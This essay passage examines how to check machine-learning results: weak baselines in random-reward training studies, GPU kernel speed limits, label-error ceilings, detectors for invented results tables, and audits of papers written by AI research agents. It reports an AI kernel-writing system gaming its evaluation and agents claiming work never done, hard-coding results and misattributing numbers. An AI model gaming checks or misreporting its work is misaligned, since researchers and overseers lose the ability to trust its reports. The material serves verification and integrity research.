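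Existing measurements partly resolve the second objection. If the better set-up added 15 points to every score, the model trained with correct rewards would reach about 93%. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested three other models that different teams had trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning. Those models scored between 76.5% and 79.4%, and Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. A score of 93% is therefore very unlikely, and the better set-up probably helps the untrained model much more than the trained one.

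The same three models also show that reinforcement learning can produce real gains. They scored 12 to 15 points above the untrained model in the same set-up, about half the 29.1-point gain that Shao and colleagues reported for correct rewards. But we can't infer from this how a model trained on random rewards would do. The 6.5-point figure in the table combines results from two evaluation set-ups, so it is only a rough estimate.

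The comparison therefore shows that these baselines can't be used to measure how much training adds to what the model could already do. It doesn't show that the training methods fail, and the essay includes no reruns. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) overstates the essay's findings by describing it as an attempted replication that failed to find improvements.

Known baselines can be misleading too. For the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 3.3% on MATH-500, Zhao and colleagues reported 9.0%, and the developers reported 35.0% on the full MATH test set with worked examples. After training on self-certainty, the model scored 53.0% on MATH-500, a gain of 18 to about 50 points depending on the baseline. For the 3B model, Zhao and colleagues reported a baseline of 54.4% on MATH-500, which is higher than the developers' 42.6% on full MATH. A checker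 who compares scores from different test sets or prompts can easily find a meaningless gap.

### What the untrained models could already do

Some of the criticized papers contain experiments directly relevant to the dispute. Wang and colleagues tested whether training on one question does more than correct the format of the model's answers by comparing it with simpler changes, some of which require no training. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500.

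| | Math-1.5B | Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, ordinary prompt | 36.0 | 51.0 |
| Untrained, four official worked examples in the prompt | 49.8 | 59.2 |
| Untrained, the training question and a solution in the prompt | 59.0 | 75.4 |
| Trained on one question, reward for format only | 65.4 | not reported |
| Trained on one question, reward for the correct answer | 72.8 | 79.2 |

Putting the question in the prompt raised the 7B model's score by 24.4 points, compared with 28.2 from training. Rewarding format alone raised the 1.5B model's score by 29.4 points, compared with 36.8 from training. Most of the apparent gain therefore did not require teaching the models any mathematics, as Chandak and colleagues had argued. But training with the correct answer did better in every comparison, so a weaker form of the paper's claim holds.

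"Format" here means more than where the model writes its answer. Even when Wang and colleagues had a second language model look for the correct answer anywhere in the response, the untrained model's accuracy stayed at about 36%. The smaller model repeated itself at the end of up to 40% of its responses, which may have kept it from reaching an answer. Training seems to have fixed this too.

In the Spurious Rewards team's follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt raised the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's baseline score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points, to about 69%. That is two points below the model's score after training on random rewards. The team maintains that its results hold with several different prompts. The post also links to models, which may allow the retest that the essay called for.

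Shao and colleagues have since made the paper's abstract more cautious. In the February 2026 version, they warn that random rewards can give Qwen models large gains that don't reflect "genuine capability improvements".

### Later work on baselines and answer formats

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, scored the same outputs twice to measure how much of a reported gain comes from the answer format. Evaluation programs often look for the final answer inside a box command, so an untrained model that ends with "The correct answer is B" can get no credit, while a trained model that puts B in a box gets credit. On 500 science questions, the measured gain from training was 30.6 points with one such program and 9.8 points with a program that accepted either format.

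Over four pairs of 7B models and three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82% of the gain came from formatting. When language models rather than Lyu's program read the answers, that share was 77%. The share was close to zero for a 32B pair trained with another method. It was also close to zero on MATH-500 and GSM8K with programs that read only the box, because both the trained and untrained models already boxed nearly all of their answers. The 82% therefore can't be applied to the mathematics scores in the 2025 dispute.

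Researchers still disagree about why random rewards help at all. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, describes three competing explanations:

- The training algorithm limits how far each update can change the model, and this limit may favour habits the model already has. In Qwen2.5-Math, one such habit is reasoning in computer code.
- The model may have seen the test questions before, which is a form of data leakage. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can reconstruct 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.
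- The effect may depend on how strong the model already is. Researchers who favour this explanation calculate that the bias in the algorithm is too small to matter, and they also find gains on models outside the Qwen family.

The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than the model. This fits the leakage explanation, but a harder exam could also shrink the gains. *Mirage or Method?*, an ICLR 2026 paper, supports the third explanation, finding that several surprising results of this kind depend on whether the model is already good at the task.

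Weak baselines are also common elsewhere. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* cites a 2024 review by McGreivy and Hakim of 76 papers that claimed to solve certain equations faster with machine learning than with ordinary numerical methods. Sixty of them made the numerical methods look worse than they should have. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) trained the same base model with each of five published methods for reducing false statements. None of the resulting models was significantly better than the base model on a common benchmark.

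A result like that can also mean that the test was too small, since a non-significant difference doesn't prove that two methods are equally good. *Big Claims, Small Margins* (2026), which compares published results on graph data with simple baselines, makes this point in its recommendations. It also advises authors to mark every number they copied from another paper, and to copy only when the data splits, input features and tuning match. Marking the copied numbers would let a checker see at once which baselines the authors had measured themselves.

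### The AI CUDA Engineer

Machine-learning programs do most of their computation on graphics processors (GPUs). A *kernel* is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU. In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented a system that uses language models to write kernels and improve them over several rounds. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested it on the 250 tasks in the KernelBench benchmark. On 186 of them, its best kernel was at least as fast as ordinary code that uses the PyTorch library.

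The median speed-up was 1.52 times on those 186 tasks and 1.34 times over all 250. Some kernels were reportedly more than 50 times faster, and the highest speed-ups credited to the system were about 150 times. But the system had gamed the evaluation, and when people outside the company timed one of the headline kernels again, it ran about three times slower than the ordinary code.

Arithmetic checks would not have caught the wrong recorded times, because the calculations based on them were mostly correct. The successes on the three difficulty levels (63, 93 and 30) add up to 186. The only slip is that Lange and colleagues describe 186 of 250 as 75%, when it is 74.4%.

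### The least time a kernel can take

A GPU has to move data between its memory and its processing units, and it has to do the calculations. Both have a maximum speed, so two limits apply:

run time ≥ bytes moved / memory bandwidth

run time ≥ operations / peak operations per second

The GPU can do both at once, so the longer of the two times is the limit. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark, recommends comparing every result with this limit. Its example multiplies two 4096 × 4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an Nvidia H100.

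| | Amount of work | Maximum speed | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 2 × 4096³ = 137 billion operations | 990 trillion per second | 0.139 ms |
| Memory | 3 × 4096² × 2 bytes = 101 million bytes | 3.35 trillion bytes per second | 0.030 ms |

The memory figure assumes that the GPU reads each input matrix once and writes the result once. The calculation takes longer, so no kernel that does all this work can finish in less than 0.139 ms. (The lab gives 0.138 ms because it rounds earlier.)

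The largest possible speed-up is the old run time divided by the minimum time. If ordinary code does this multiplication in 0.20 ms, no kernel can run more than 1.4 times as fast. A speed-up of 150 times would require a run time of 0.0013 ms, about a hundredth of the minimum.

Memory bandwidth usually limits the speed of simple operations. Adding 1 to each of a billion 16-bit numbers takes a billion additions, but the GPU also has to read 2 billion bytes and write 2 billion. Moving those 4 billion bytes takes at least 1.19 ms on an H100. If the ordinary code needs 1.5 ms, the largest possible speed-up is 1.26.

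A very large speed-up can be real if the ordinary code does unnecessary work. Lange and colleagues reported speed-ups of more than 50 times for some operations, including multiplication by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. The simplest code treats it as a full matrix and multiplies all the zeros. For 4096 × 4096 matrices of 32-bit numbers, this takes an H100 at least 2.05 ms at its ordinary 32-bit rate of about 67 trillion operations per second. A better kernel only multiplies each row of the other matrix by one number. Its limit is the time needed to read that matrix and write the result, which is 0.040 ms, or 51 times less. The checker therefore has to calculate the limit from the work the task requires, not the work the old code did.

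### How strict the limit is

The limit assumes that the GPU always runs at its peak rate, that the kernel starts instantly and that no data has to be read twice. Even good kernels usually take longer, so the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab treats a result very close to the limit as another reason to investigate. It also advises inspecting high-scoring kernels by hand, because automatic checks miss some false results.

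A kernel can sometimes beat the calculated limit honestly, though, if the checker's assumptions are wrong:

- A small input may still be in the chip's fast cache from an earlier run, so the GPU doesn't need to read it from main memory.
- The kernel may use less precise numbers, which the GPU can process faster. This is only a fair comparison if the task allows it.
- There may be a method that needs fewer operations. The figure of 2 × 4096³ is for the standard way of multiplying matrices, and cleverer methods need somewhat fewer.

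Like the granularity check, a hardware limit can prove a result wrong only if the checker has understood the experiment correctly. But a misunderstanding rarely changes a time by more than a small factor, so it can't explain a result that is a hundred times too fast.

Many of the original KernelBench tasks took only microseconds. Starting a kernel can take longer than such a short calculation, and the measured speed-up then depends mostly on the starting time. The lab therefore enlarged the tasks so that most take between 1 and 15 ms. Other tasks had flaws that timing could not reveal. When the evaluation organization METR reviewed the benchmark, it removed 43 tasks, including some whose correct output was always the same constant, where an enormous speed-up can be physically possible but worthless.

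### Perfect scores and wrong labels

Accuracy has a practical upper limit as well, because test sets contain mistakes. In 2021, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller had people recheck suspicious labels in several popular test sets and confirmed 54 wrong labels among the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. A classifier that recognized every image correctly would disagree with those 54 labels and score 99.46%.

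A claim of 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore hard to believe. The classifier would have to get all the other images right and also repeat all 54 mistakes. Some mistakes are easy to repeat because the image is blurry or looks like the wrong class. But even with an independent 90% chance of repeating each one, the classifier would repeat all 54 only about 0.3% of the time. It is much more likely that the test images and their labels were in the training data, or that accuracy on the training set was reported by mistake.

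Unlike a chip's maximum speed, this limit can be exceeded. A classifier can score 99.6%, above the 99.46% limit, by matching 14 of the 54 wrong labels and classifying every other image correctly. The checker also has to know how many test images the paper used. A random sample of 100 has a 58% chance of containing none of the wrong labels, so a perfect score on it would not be suspicious for this reason. And if the paper rounds to whole percentages, "100%" can mean 99.5%.

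### Why a flag should lead to a rerun

Unlike the other checks, plausibility checks can flag real breakthroughs, which also look implausible. Suppose 50 papers each report a gain of 20 points, and 40 of those gains come from mistakes. A reviewer who rejected all 50 papers would be right 80% of the time but would also reject the 10 real advances.

The 2025 re-evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues contains such an advance. Most of the gains they checked were much smaller than the original papers had reported, but the model Open Reasoner Zero scored 83.9% on MATH-500 in their set-up, compared with 64.6% for its untrained base model. This gain of 19.3 points is nearly as large as the 21.4 points from random rewards, so size alone doesn't show whether a gain is real.

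Rejecting the random-reward result would have been a mistake, even though it sounds absurd that a model could improve when a coin toss decides its rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) finds that training with random rewards has systematic effects. When the training inputs were strings of random tokens, the results for OLMo-2 differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came with them. A Qwen and a Llama model showed the same pattern. Rejecting the original paper would have hidden a real effect, although the effect probably isn't the new reasoning ability that many readers took it for.

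Checks against known results also favour what the field already believes. If most published baselines for a model are too low, a correct one will look suspicious. The checks will also usually miss an invented gain of two points, while an honest researcher who reports a gain of 20 has to answer questions.

A flag is therefore a good reason to repeat the measurement, which often takes little time or compute. Timing a kernel again on another machine takes seconds. If the authors have kept the model's outputs, anyone can score them with a second program on an ordinary computer, as Lyu did. If they have released the trained model, somebody can test it and the untrained one with the same prompts and settings. Repeating the training takes much more compute and is only worth doing if the gain still appears in these tests.

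## Tables written without experiments: what invented numbers look like

Language models can write a whole paper, including results for experiments that nobody ran. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* (2026) describes a test of 13 models in which one prompt asked for a machine-learning paper with "completely made-up benchmark results". Grok-4 initially resisted some of the test's prompts, but in one instance it answered this one with a fictional paper and fake benchmark data.

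In *TAB-AUDIT*, Shuo Huang, Yan Peng and Lizhen Qu studied what tables of invented results look like. They had language models write natural-language processing (NLP) papers with invented results, then trained a detector to tell these from papers written by people. The detector looks for statistical patterns and doesn't test whether the numbers are possible.

### The collection of invented papers

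The collection has 1,173 AI-generated papers and 1,215 human-written ones. For each AI-generated paper, Huang and colleagues grouped recent preprints by topic, gave a language model several abstracts from one line of research, and asked it to find a gap, propose an idea and write a complete paper with results tables. The topics, baselines and benchmarks therefore come from real research, but no experiment produced the scores. GPT-4o wrote 976 of the AI-generated papers. The newer GPT-5.2 wrote the other 197, which the researchers used only for testing.

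Three doctoral students in computer science judged 50 of the tables, half of them invented, without seeing the rest of the papers. Their AUC was 0.66, meaning they found the invented table more suspicious in about 66% of the pairs of one invented and one real table. Guessing would give 50%. The exact AUC, 0.6608, passes a granularity check because it equals 413 of the 25 × 25 = 625 possible pairs. Three volunteers are too few to show how well experts can do this.

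Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, argue that nobody can tell an invented results table from a real one. They print two small tables of sentiment-classification results, ask readers to pick the real one, and then reveal that both are invented. But they didn't test any readers, and one of the tables contains a clue that it is invented. RoBERTa-base, which was designed to improve on BERT, scores 6.5 points below BERT-base, and anyone who knows these models would want an explanation for that.

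### Signs in the numbers

Keita and Homan's other table is more believable, but both of its columns rise steadily from first row to last. Such tidiness is one of the signs that Huang and colleagues measured. They compared human-written tables with tables by GPT-4o, a Qwen model and Llama 3.1 8B. The effect size is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical standard deviation within the groups. The last two columns give the smallest and the average *d* over the three models.

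| Property | Human | GPT-4o | Smallest *d* | Average *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows where one cell is the difference between two others | 49.7% | 23.5% | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Rows where one cell is the percentage change between two others | 35.7% | 16.9% | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Share of numbers equal to the most common value | 11.3% | 19.9% | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Columns that only rise or only fall | 19.0% | 41.8% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
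| Strength of the trend down a column (0 to 1) | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Sortedness of columns (0 to 1) | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Decimal places per number | 1.59 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Consistency of direction between neighbouring cells | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.35 |

Recomputing the effect sizes from the published averages and standard deviations gives the same values, which are moderate. If a property followed a bell curve in both groups, a *d* of 0.64 would give an AUC of about 0.67, close to the three students' result.

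Invented tables may have low values in the first two rows because real authors more often print a column for the gain over the baseline. A table without that column usually has no cells related by subtraction, so a low value doesn't mean that the invented tables contain arithmetic errors. A match can also be a coincidence. For example, a row with accuracies of 71.2 and 72.5 and an error bar of 1.3 counts as containing a difference, although the error bar is unrelated to the gap.

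Tidy columns also have innocent causes. Authors sort rows by score, and accuracy tends to rise down a table that lists models from smallest to largest. Invented tables report fewer decimal places, which makes granularity checks on them less selective.

*Benford's Curse* (2025) may explain part of the repetition. In many collections of numbers, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. The paper reports this skew in a large body of text used to train language models, and a similar skew in the wrong digits that models produce on numerical tasks. However, those digits came from calculation mistakes rather than invented results. A first-digit test would also be useless on most accuracy tables, because real scores rarely begin with 1.

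### Comparing the digits with the headings

Huang and colleagues put most emphasis on another feature. They expected a language model to imitate the headings of a results table more easily than the digits. To measure this, they have a second language model, the *observer*, read each table in two versions. One has the headings, row labels and layout with every number masked, and the other has only the numbers, split into single digits. For each version they calculate the perplexity (PPL), which is high when the observer finds the text hard to predict. The *mismatch* compares the two:

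mismatch = slog1p(PPL of digits − PPL of headings), where slog1p(z) = sign(z) × log(1 + |z|)

The logarithm keeps a few extreme tables from dominating. If the perplexity is 9 for the digits and 5 for the headings, the difference is 4 and the mismatch is log(1 + 4), or 1.61. Swapping the two perplexities gives −1.61. A high value means that the digits are unusual for a table with such ordinary headings. Because both perplexities come from the same table, the effects of its topic and formatting partly cancel.

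For each feature, the detector takes the median over all the tables in a paper, so one invented table among five real ones has little effect on the paper's score.

The results don't justify the emphasis on the mismatch. The table shows how well different groups of features separate GPT-4o's papers from human ones when GPT-2 is the observer. The researchers set each threshold to flag about 5% of human papers.

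| Features used | AUC | GPT-4o papers detected | Human papers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | 0.637 | 14.4% | 4.4% |
| Perplexity of headings | 0.850 | 18.5% | 6.4% |
| Perplexity of digits | 0.890 | 25.6% | 3.9% |
| Numerical signs | 0.950 | 70.3% | 5.4% |
| Shape of the table | 0.963 | 85.1% | 4.9% |
| All features, best classifier | 0.987 | 93.3% | 5.4% |

The mismatch is the weakest feature. With larger observers its AUC rises to 0.756 and 0.794, but the headings alone still do better.

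The strongest group of features describes the table's shape, including the number of rows and columns and the proportion taken up by headers. Shape doesn't depend on whether anybody ran the experiment. An honest author could ask GPT-4o to lay out real results in a small, neat table, and invented numbers could fill a large, messy one. The collection contains no AI-written papers with real results, so we can't tell from the study whether the detector recognizes invented numbers or just GPT-4o's way of making tables. This is a serious weakness, because many honest authors now write with the help of language models.

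### Detection of a newer model's papers

The full detector found 182 of the 195 GPT-4o papers in the test set (93.3%) but only 43 of the 197 GPT-5.2 papers (21.8%). It flagged 11 of the 203 human papers (5.4%) in both tests. The AUC fell much less, from 0.987 to 0.883.

Both results can be true because the AUC averages over all thresholds, while the detection rate depends on a single strict one. If every invented paper scored higher than 88 of 100 human papers and lower than the other 12, the AUC would be 0.88, but a threshold that flagged only five of the human papers would catch none of the invented ones.

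The GPT-5.2 results are a milder version of this. The 43 detected papers scored higher than nearly all the human papers. The overall AUC of 0.883 implies that the 154 missed papers scored higher than about 86% of human papers on average. A threshold low enough to catch a typical missed paper would therefore also flag about one human paper in seven.

A simpler version of the detector, which uses only the perplexity features and has Llama as the observer, shows the same trade-off. In the main test it found 9.6% of the GPT-5.2 papers and flagged 4.0% of the human ones. In a supplementary test with different training and test sets, it found 89.8% but flagged 14.9% of the human papers, three times the target. (The 4.0% is impossible for 203 human papers, because eight would be 3.9% and nine would be 4.4%. Two other false-alarm rates in the main test have the same problem, and all three fit 200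 papers, so a few papers were probably missing.)

Huang and colleagues also state that tables from a single short prompt are easier to detect than those from the full procedure, which is doubtful. They report an AUC of 0.973 for the single-prompt tables, lower than the 0.987 for GPT-4o's full papers, and they give the number of examples as 20 in one place and 398 in another.

### What a flag means for an author

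The detection rate at a low false-alarm rate matters much more than the AUC when the result could be used to accuse an author. An accusation also requires an estimate of how common invented tables are. Suppose 20 of 1,000 submitted papers contain them.

| Writer of the invented papers | Invented papers flagged | Honest papers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19 of 20 | 53 of 980 | 26% |
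| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 20 | 53 of 980 | 8% |

Most flagged authors would be innocent in either case. A stricter threshold would flag fewer innocent authors but miss more invented papers. The researchers also had only 51 human papers with which to set the threshold. Five per cent of 51 is between two and three, so the threshold depends on the scores of a few papers.

The false-alarm rate can also change from one group of papers to another. Huang and colleagues ran the detector on 1,469 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, a leading NLP conference. A false-alarm rate of 5% would have produced about 73 flags even if every paper were honest, but the detector flagged only 17. The threshold was evidently too strict for these papers, and all 17 flags could be false alarms. The researchers recommend using the detector to choose papers to read by hand, not as evidence of misconduct.

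An exact consistency check finds contradictions within a single paper, such as a score of 71.5% on 30 questions that the model answered once, so it doesn't depend on what other authors' tables look like. The author can also answer it with a specific fact, such as the number of runs, whereas an author whose columns are too neatly sorted can do little except produce the original outputs. However, the statistical detector doesn't need the size of the test set, and it still works on tables where every value is arithmetically possible.

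### Exact checks on invented results

Huang and colleagues didn't run granularity checks on their invented tables, and there seems to be no published study that applies them to results made up by language models. The examples they print suggest that arithmetic checks, at least, would find little in GPT-5.2's papers. One table gives the scores of four systems in four language settings, and all four averages are correct within rounding. Another paper, about extracting information from clinical notes in English and Turkish, lists retrieval and reranking times that add up to the stated totals, and several scores repeated in a second table match the originals. The paper doesn't give the size of the test set, so readers can't check the scores for granularity.

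The detector gave the paper with the four averages a score of 0.75. This is above the threshold of about 0.60 in the ACL test, so the paper would have stood out there even though the averages in its table are correct.

The closest available test of granularity checks on fabricated results used psychology articles. Crone (2025), in *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?*, compared 70 articles retracted for fabricated or falsified data with 366 similar articles, mostly from the same journals and years. Only some of the articles contained numbers suitable for each test.

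| | Retracted articles | Comparison articles |
|---|---|---|
| Means that pass GRIM | 98.0% of 831 | 98.5% of 596 |
| Mean and standard deviation pairs that pass GRIMMER | 97.6% of 709 | 98.5% of 458 |
| p-values that statcheck finds inconsistent, without changing significance | 5.87% | 9.27% |
| p-values that statcheck finds inconsistent, changing significance | 0.87% | 1.77% |
| Median effect size (*d*) | 0.95 | 0.57 |

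The granularity checks hardly distinguished the retracted articles from the others, and the retracted articles had fewer p-value errors. Crone suggests that fraudsters may take extra care over their reporting. Another likely reason is that some of them invented the raw data and used ordinary software to calculate the means, which always pass the checks when produced this way.

The GRIM and GRIMMER results are weaker evidence than one would expect from the large number of means. Many articles didn't report group sizes, so Crone estimated them by dividing the participants equally among the groups. An author can also repeat the same habits across articles, and the social psychologist Diederik Stapel, who fabricated data for 55 studies, has many retracted papers in the fields that dominate the sample.

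The effect sizes were more informative. In 19 of the 36 retracted articles with enough data for a separate test, they were significantly larger than in the comparison articles. Comparing effect sizes is a plausibility check, similar to comparing a reported gain with what other groups have achieved.

An earlier experiment, *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* (2019), supports this. Researchers fabricated results for well-known psychology experiments, and the investigators compared them with real results. Unusually large effects and unusual patterns in the variances identified the fabricated results fairly well, while tests of digits did no better than chance. The investigators still argued against widespread, possibly automatic use of such tools, because fabricated data can be irregular in one respect and normal in another.

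### Writers who know the checks

A person or program that knows the consistency checks can pass all of them by inventing counts instead of scores and having software calculate the rest. This works for the runs behind a mean and error bar and for a confusion matrix. Asking authors to print their counts helps readers find honest mistakes, but it doesn't stop anyone from inventing them.

Keeping the checks secret wouldn't help much, because anyone who knows how to calculate an average can work most of them out. Plausibility checks are harder to satisfy, but they usually miss small invented gains.

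Detailed instructions can remove most statistical signs of fabrication too. In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent 12 datasets of patients for fictional eye studies. Of 304 tests for signs of fabrication, 103 (33.9%) found one. Some were careless errors, such as wrongly calculated ages and first appointments at weekends. The researchers then gave a customized version of the model detailed instructions for avoiding such signs. In 12 new datasets, 14 of 304 tests (4.6%) found one, and four datasets passed as authentic. These were patient records rather than results tables, but a detector that checks for sorted columns and repeated values probably has the same weakness.

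The remaining evidence has to come from outside the table. Keita and Homan want conferences to require a signed record of each experiment. Software would create the record during the run, and an independent service would hold the signing key so that the author couldn't change the record later. It would contain the scores, the hardware activity and a digital fingerprint of the code. Reviewers would notice if the numbers in the paper didn't match the record.

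Such a record would stop an author from typing invented numbers into a table, but not from running a program that keeps the processor busy and then prints scores chosen in advance. Keita and Homan argue that faking results this way would take most of the work of real research. That seems too optimistic, because wasting computing time is much easier than getting a new method to work. But the fingerprint would tie the author to the exact code that ran, and anyone who obtained that code could see where the scores came from.

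## Papers by agents that ran experiments: real numbers in the wrong place

AI agents that run experiments leave behind code, logs and result files, so a checker can compare the numbers in their papers with what the programs produced. Many of the wrong numbers found this way are real results from a different experiment, which consistency checks rarely catch.

### 135 papers by nine agents

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave nine AI agents the same 15 open research problems. Ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, proposed the problems as unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. For each problem, an agent received the original paper with its code and data, and had to submit a new paper with its own code and logs. It could use the internet and had no time limit. The instructions required every number in the new paper to trace to an entry in the logs.

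Most of these papers are outside machine learning. The problems they study come mainly from quantum computing, plasma physics, computational chemistry and materials science. Only three of the 15 count as scientific machine learning, although some of the others also train models. Many of the results are energies, errors and other continuous quantities, so a granularity check would be of little use.

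The language model GPT-6-Astra graded each submission four times against a list of criteria. A submission passed the integrity check only if it met every integrity criterion in at least three of the four gradings. Of the 135 submissions, 21 passed this check, but none of those 21 also met all the other conditions. The table shows the most common reasons for failure. A submission can have several.

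| Agent | Failed, of 15 | Numbers contradict the records | Paper and code don't match | Claims work never done | Held-out data used in development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 9 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude-Opus-5.5 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude-Opus-5 | 15 | 14 | 12 | 11 | 2 |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 15 | 12 | 15 | 9 | 4 |
| Claude-Fable-5 | 15 | 13 | 15 | 9 | 4 |
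| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15 | 13 | 13 | 9 | 3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 12 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 15 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 114 | 85 | 90 | 68 | 23 |

The three remaining categories are misleading comparisons or conclusions (21 submissions), misreported baselines (15) and hard-coded results presented as computed (2).

The row for GPT-6-Astra is inconsistent with the figure's caption. Four of its submissions failed, and according to the caption, each failed submission has at least one of the seven kinds of problem. But the row has only two flags across all seven. At least two of the failures must have another cause, possibly tied votes, which count as failures.

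Some of the text also seems to describe an earlier version of the benchmark. It mentions 105 submissions (seven agents times 15 problems) and calls GPT-5.6-Sol the only agent that passed the integrity check, although the main table lists three that did. Those statements were probably correct when somebody wrote them, so human authors also leave real numbers in the wrong place.

The pass rate depends on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions. It passed 12, while the official judge had passed 6, and the two agreed on 22. The official judge is also the same model as the most successful agent. Both judges found the fewest problems in the papers by OpenAI's agents, which gives the ranking some support. But the comparison doesn't show which judge is closer to a human expert.

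### What the failed criteria have in common

Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-analysed all 540 judgments (135 submissions graded four times) to see which integrity criteria the submissions had failed. Criteria that compare the paper with the work failed most often:

| Criterion | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| The paper matches the code | 52% |
| Numbers trace to recorded results | 38% |
| The paper discloses what was held fixed | 32% |
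| The work followed the method stated in advance | 27% |
| Claims about what the agent ran are true | 26% |
| The baseline is honest | 8% |
| Results aren't selectively reported | 5% |
| Results aren't hard-coded | 1% |

The errors are typically small differences between what the paper reports and what the agent did. One paper reports 400 rounds of training, but the logs record 320. Another describes an "identical schedule" for conditions that had different schedules, and a third includes a term in its model that the final simulation never applied.

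### Tracing 256 numbers by hand

A failed criterion doesn't show whether a wrong number had no source or came from the wrong experiment. To find out, Alfaqeeh and colleagues looked for the sources of 256 numbers from 18 submissions. The annotators saw each number in its sentence or table cell, with the three best-matching entries from the agent's result files, and could also open other files.

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
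|---|---|---|
| Traceable | The files give this value for the quantity described | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for another experiment, metric, run or statistic | 47 |
| Not found | No entry supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, or the software misread it | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) existed in the agent's files but belonged to something else. The sample deliberately included many numbers that were easy to trace. Correcting for this lowers the estimated share to 81%.

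One paper gives an error of 0.045 for its proposed method, but in the files 0.0453 is the standard deviation of a different experiment. Another reports the baseline's score of 0.9992 as its own method's score. The six numbers that the annotators couldn't find aren't necessarily fabricated. Some are quoted from earlier papers, and the agent may have calculated others while writing without saving them.

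The labels are fairly reliable. Two annotators agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers that both examined, although both belonged to the research team.

The four-in-five figure is weaker evidence against fabrication than it seems, because an agent's files contain so many numbers that almost any value occurs somewhere in them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this by adding 7 to the last digit of reported numbers, so that 0.4583 became 0.4590. Of the altered values, 88% still matched an entry in the files, so an invented number would usually have been labelled "wrong source" too.

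The better evidence for misattribution is that the numbers usually matched a closely related quantity, such as the same score for the baseline. Only a few matched an unrelated line, such as a timer that happened to read 1.57 seconds. But the study gives no count of how many of the 47 were of each kind, so the split between misattributed and fabricated numbers is uncertain.

### When a misattributed number passes

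Suppose an agent tests two versions of a method on the 500 questions of MATH-500. The main version answers 342 correctly (68.4%), and a variant with a longer prompt answers 351 correctly (70.2%). If the paper reports 70.2% for the main version, the number passes a granularity check because it is a real score on the same 500 questions.

A misattributed number can still fail a granularity check if the two experiments used test sets of different sizes. An AIME score of 73.3% (22 out of 30) is impossible on MATH-500, where 366 correct answers give 73.2% and 367 give 73.4%. But about a third of AIME scores, such as 70.0%, are possible on both. A score from a quick trial on 100 of the 500 questions always passes, because every whole percentage is possible on 500 questions.

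An average that includes the misplaced number can also reveal the error. Suppose the main version scored 60.0% on a second benchmark, and a script used the correct scores to calculate an average of 64.2%. If the table shows scores of 70.2% and 60.0%, their average should be 65.1%, so the arithmetic check fails. If the agent instead calculated the average from the numbers in the table, the check passes.

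The third possibility is that the error bar is correct but the mean beside it is really the score of a single run. Suppose three AIME runs get 21, 22 and 24 questions right out of 30. The correct result is 74.4 ± 5.1, where 5.1 is the sample standard deviation. If the agent reports the middle run's score as the mean, the result becomes 73.3 ± 5.1. A mean of 73.3% requires 66 correct answers across the three runs, and no three runs with that total have a standard deviation of 5.1. They can have a standard error of 5.1, though, so the check works only if the paper specifies whether its error bars are standard deviations or standard errors.

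### A checker that looks for the source

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that compares a paper with the agent's files. It looks for a result with the right value and the right description:

1. It extracts every number with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent, together with the surrounding text. For a number in a table, this is the row label, the column heading and the caption.
2. It searches the result files for values that round to the reported number. It ignores the paper itself, the code and the agent's notes, because a number in those isn't evidence that an experiment produced it.
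3. It scores how well the words around the number match the words attached to each result.
4. It repeats the search with ten *decoys*, which are values slightly above or below the reported one. For 0.4583, they run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.

If S is the number of words that the two descriptions share, U the number of different words in both together and C the number of words around the reported number, the score is

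S/√(U × C)

When a number has nine relevant words around it and a result has a three-word description, the score is 3/√(9 × 9) = 0.33 if all three words match and 1/√(11 × 9) = 0.10 if only one does.

The program certifies a number if its score is at least 0.12 and no decoy scores as high. The decoys matter when a file contains many similar results with similar names, because a wrong value could then easily match well by chance.

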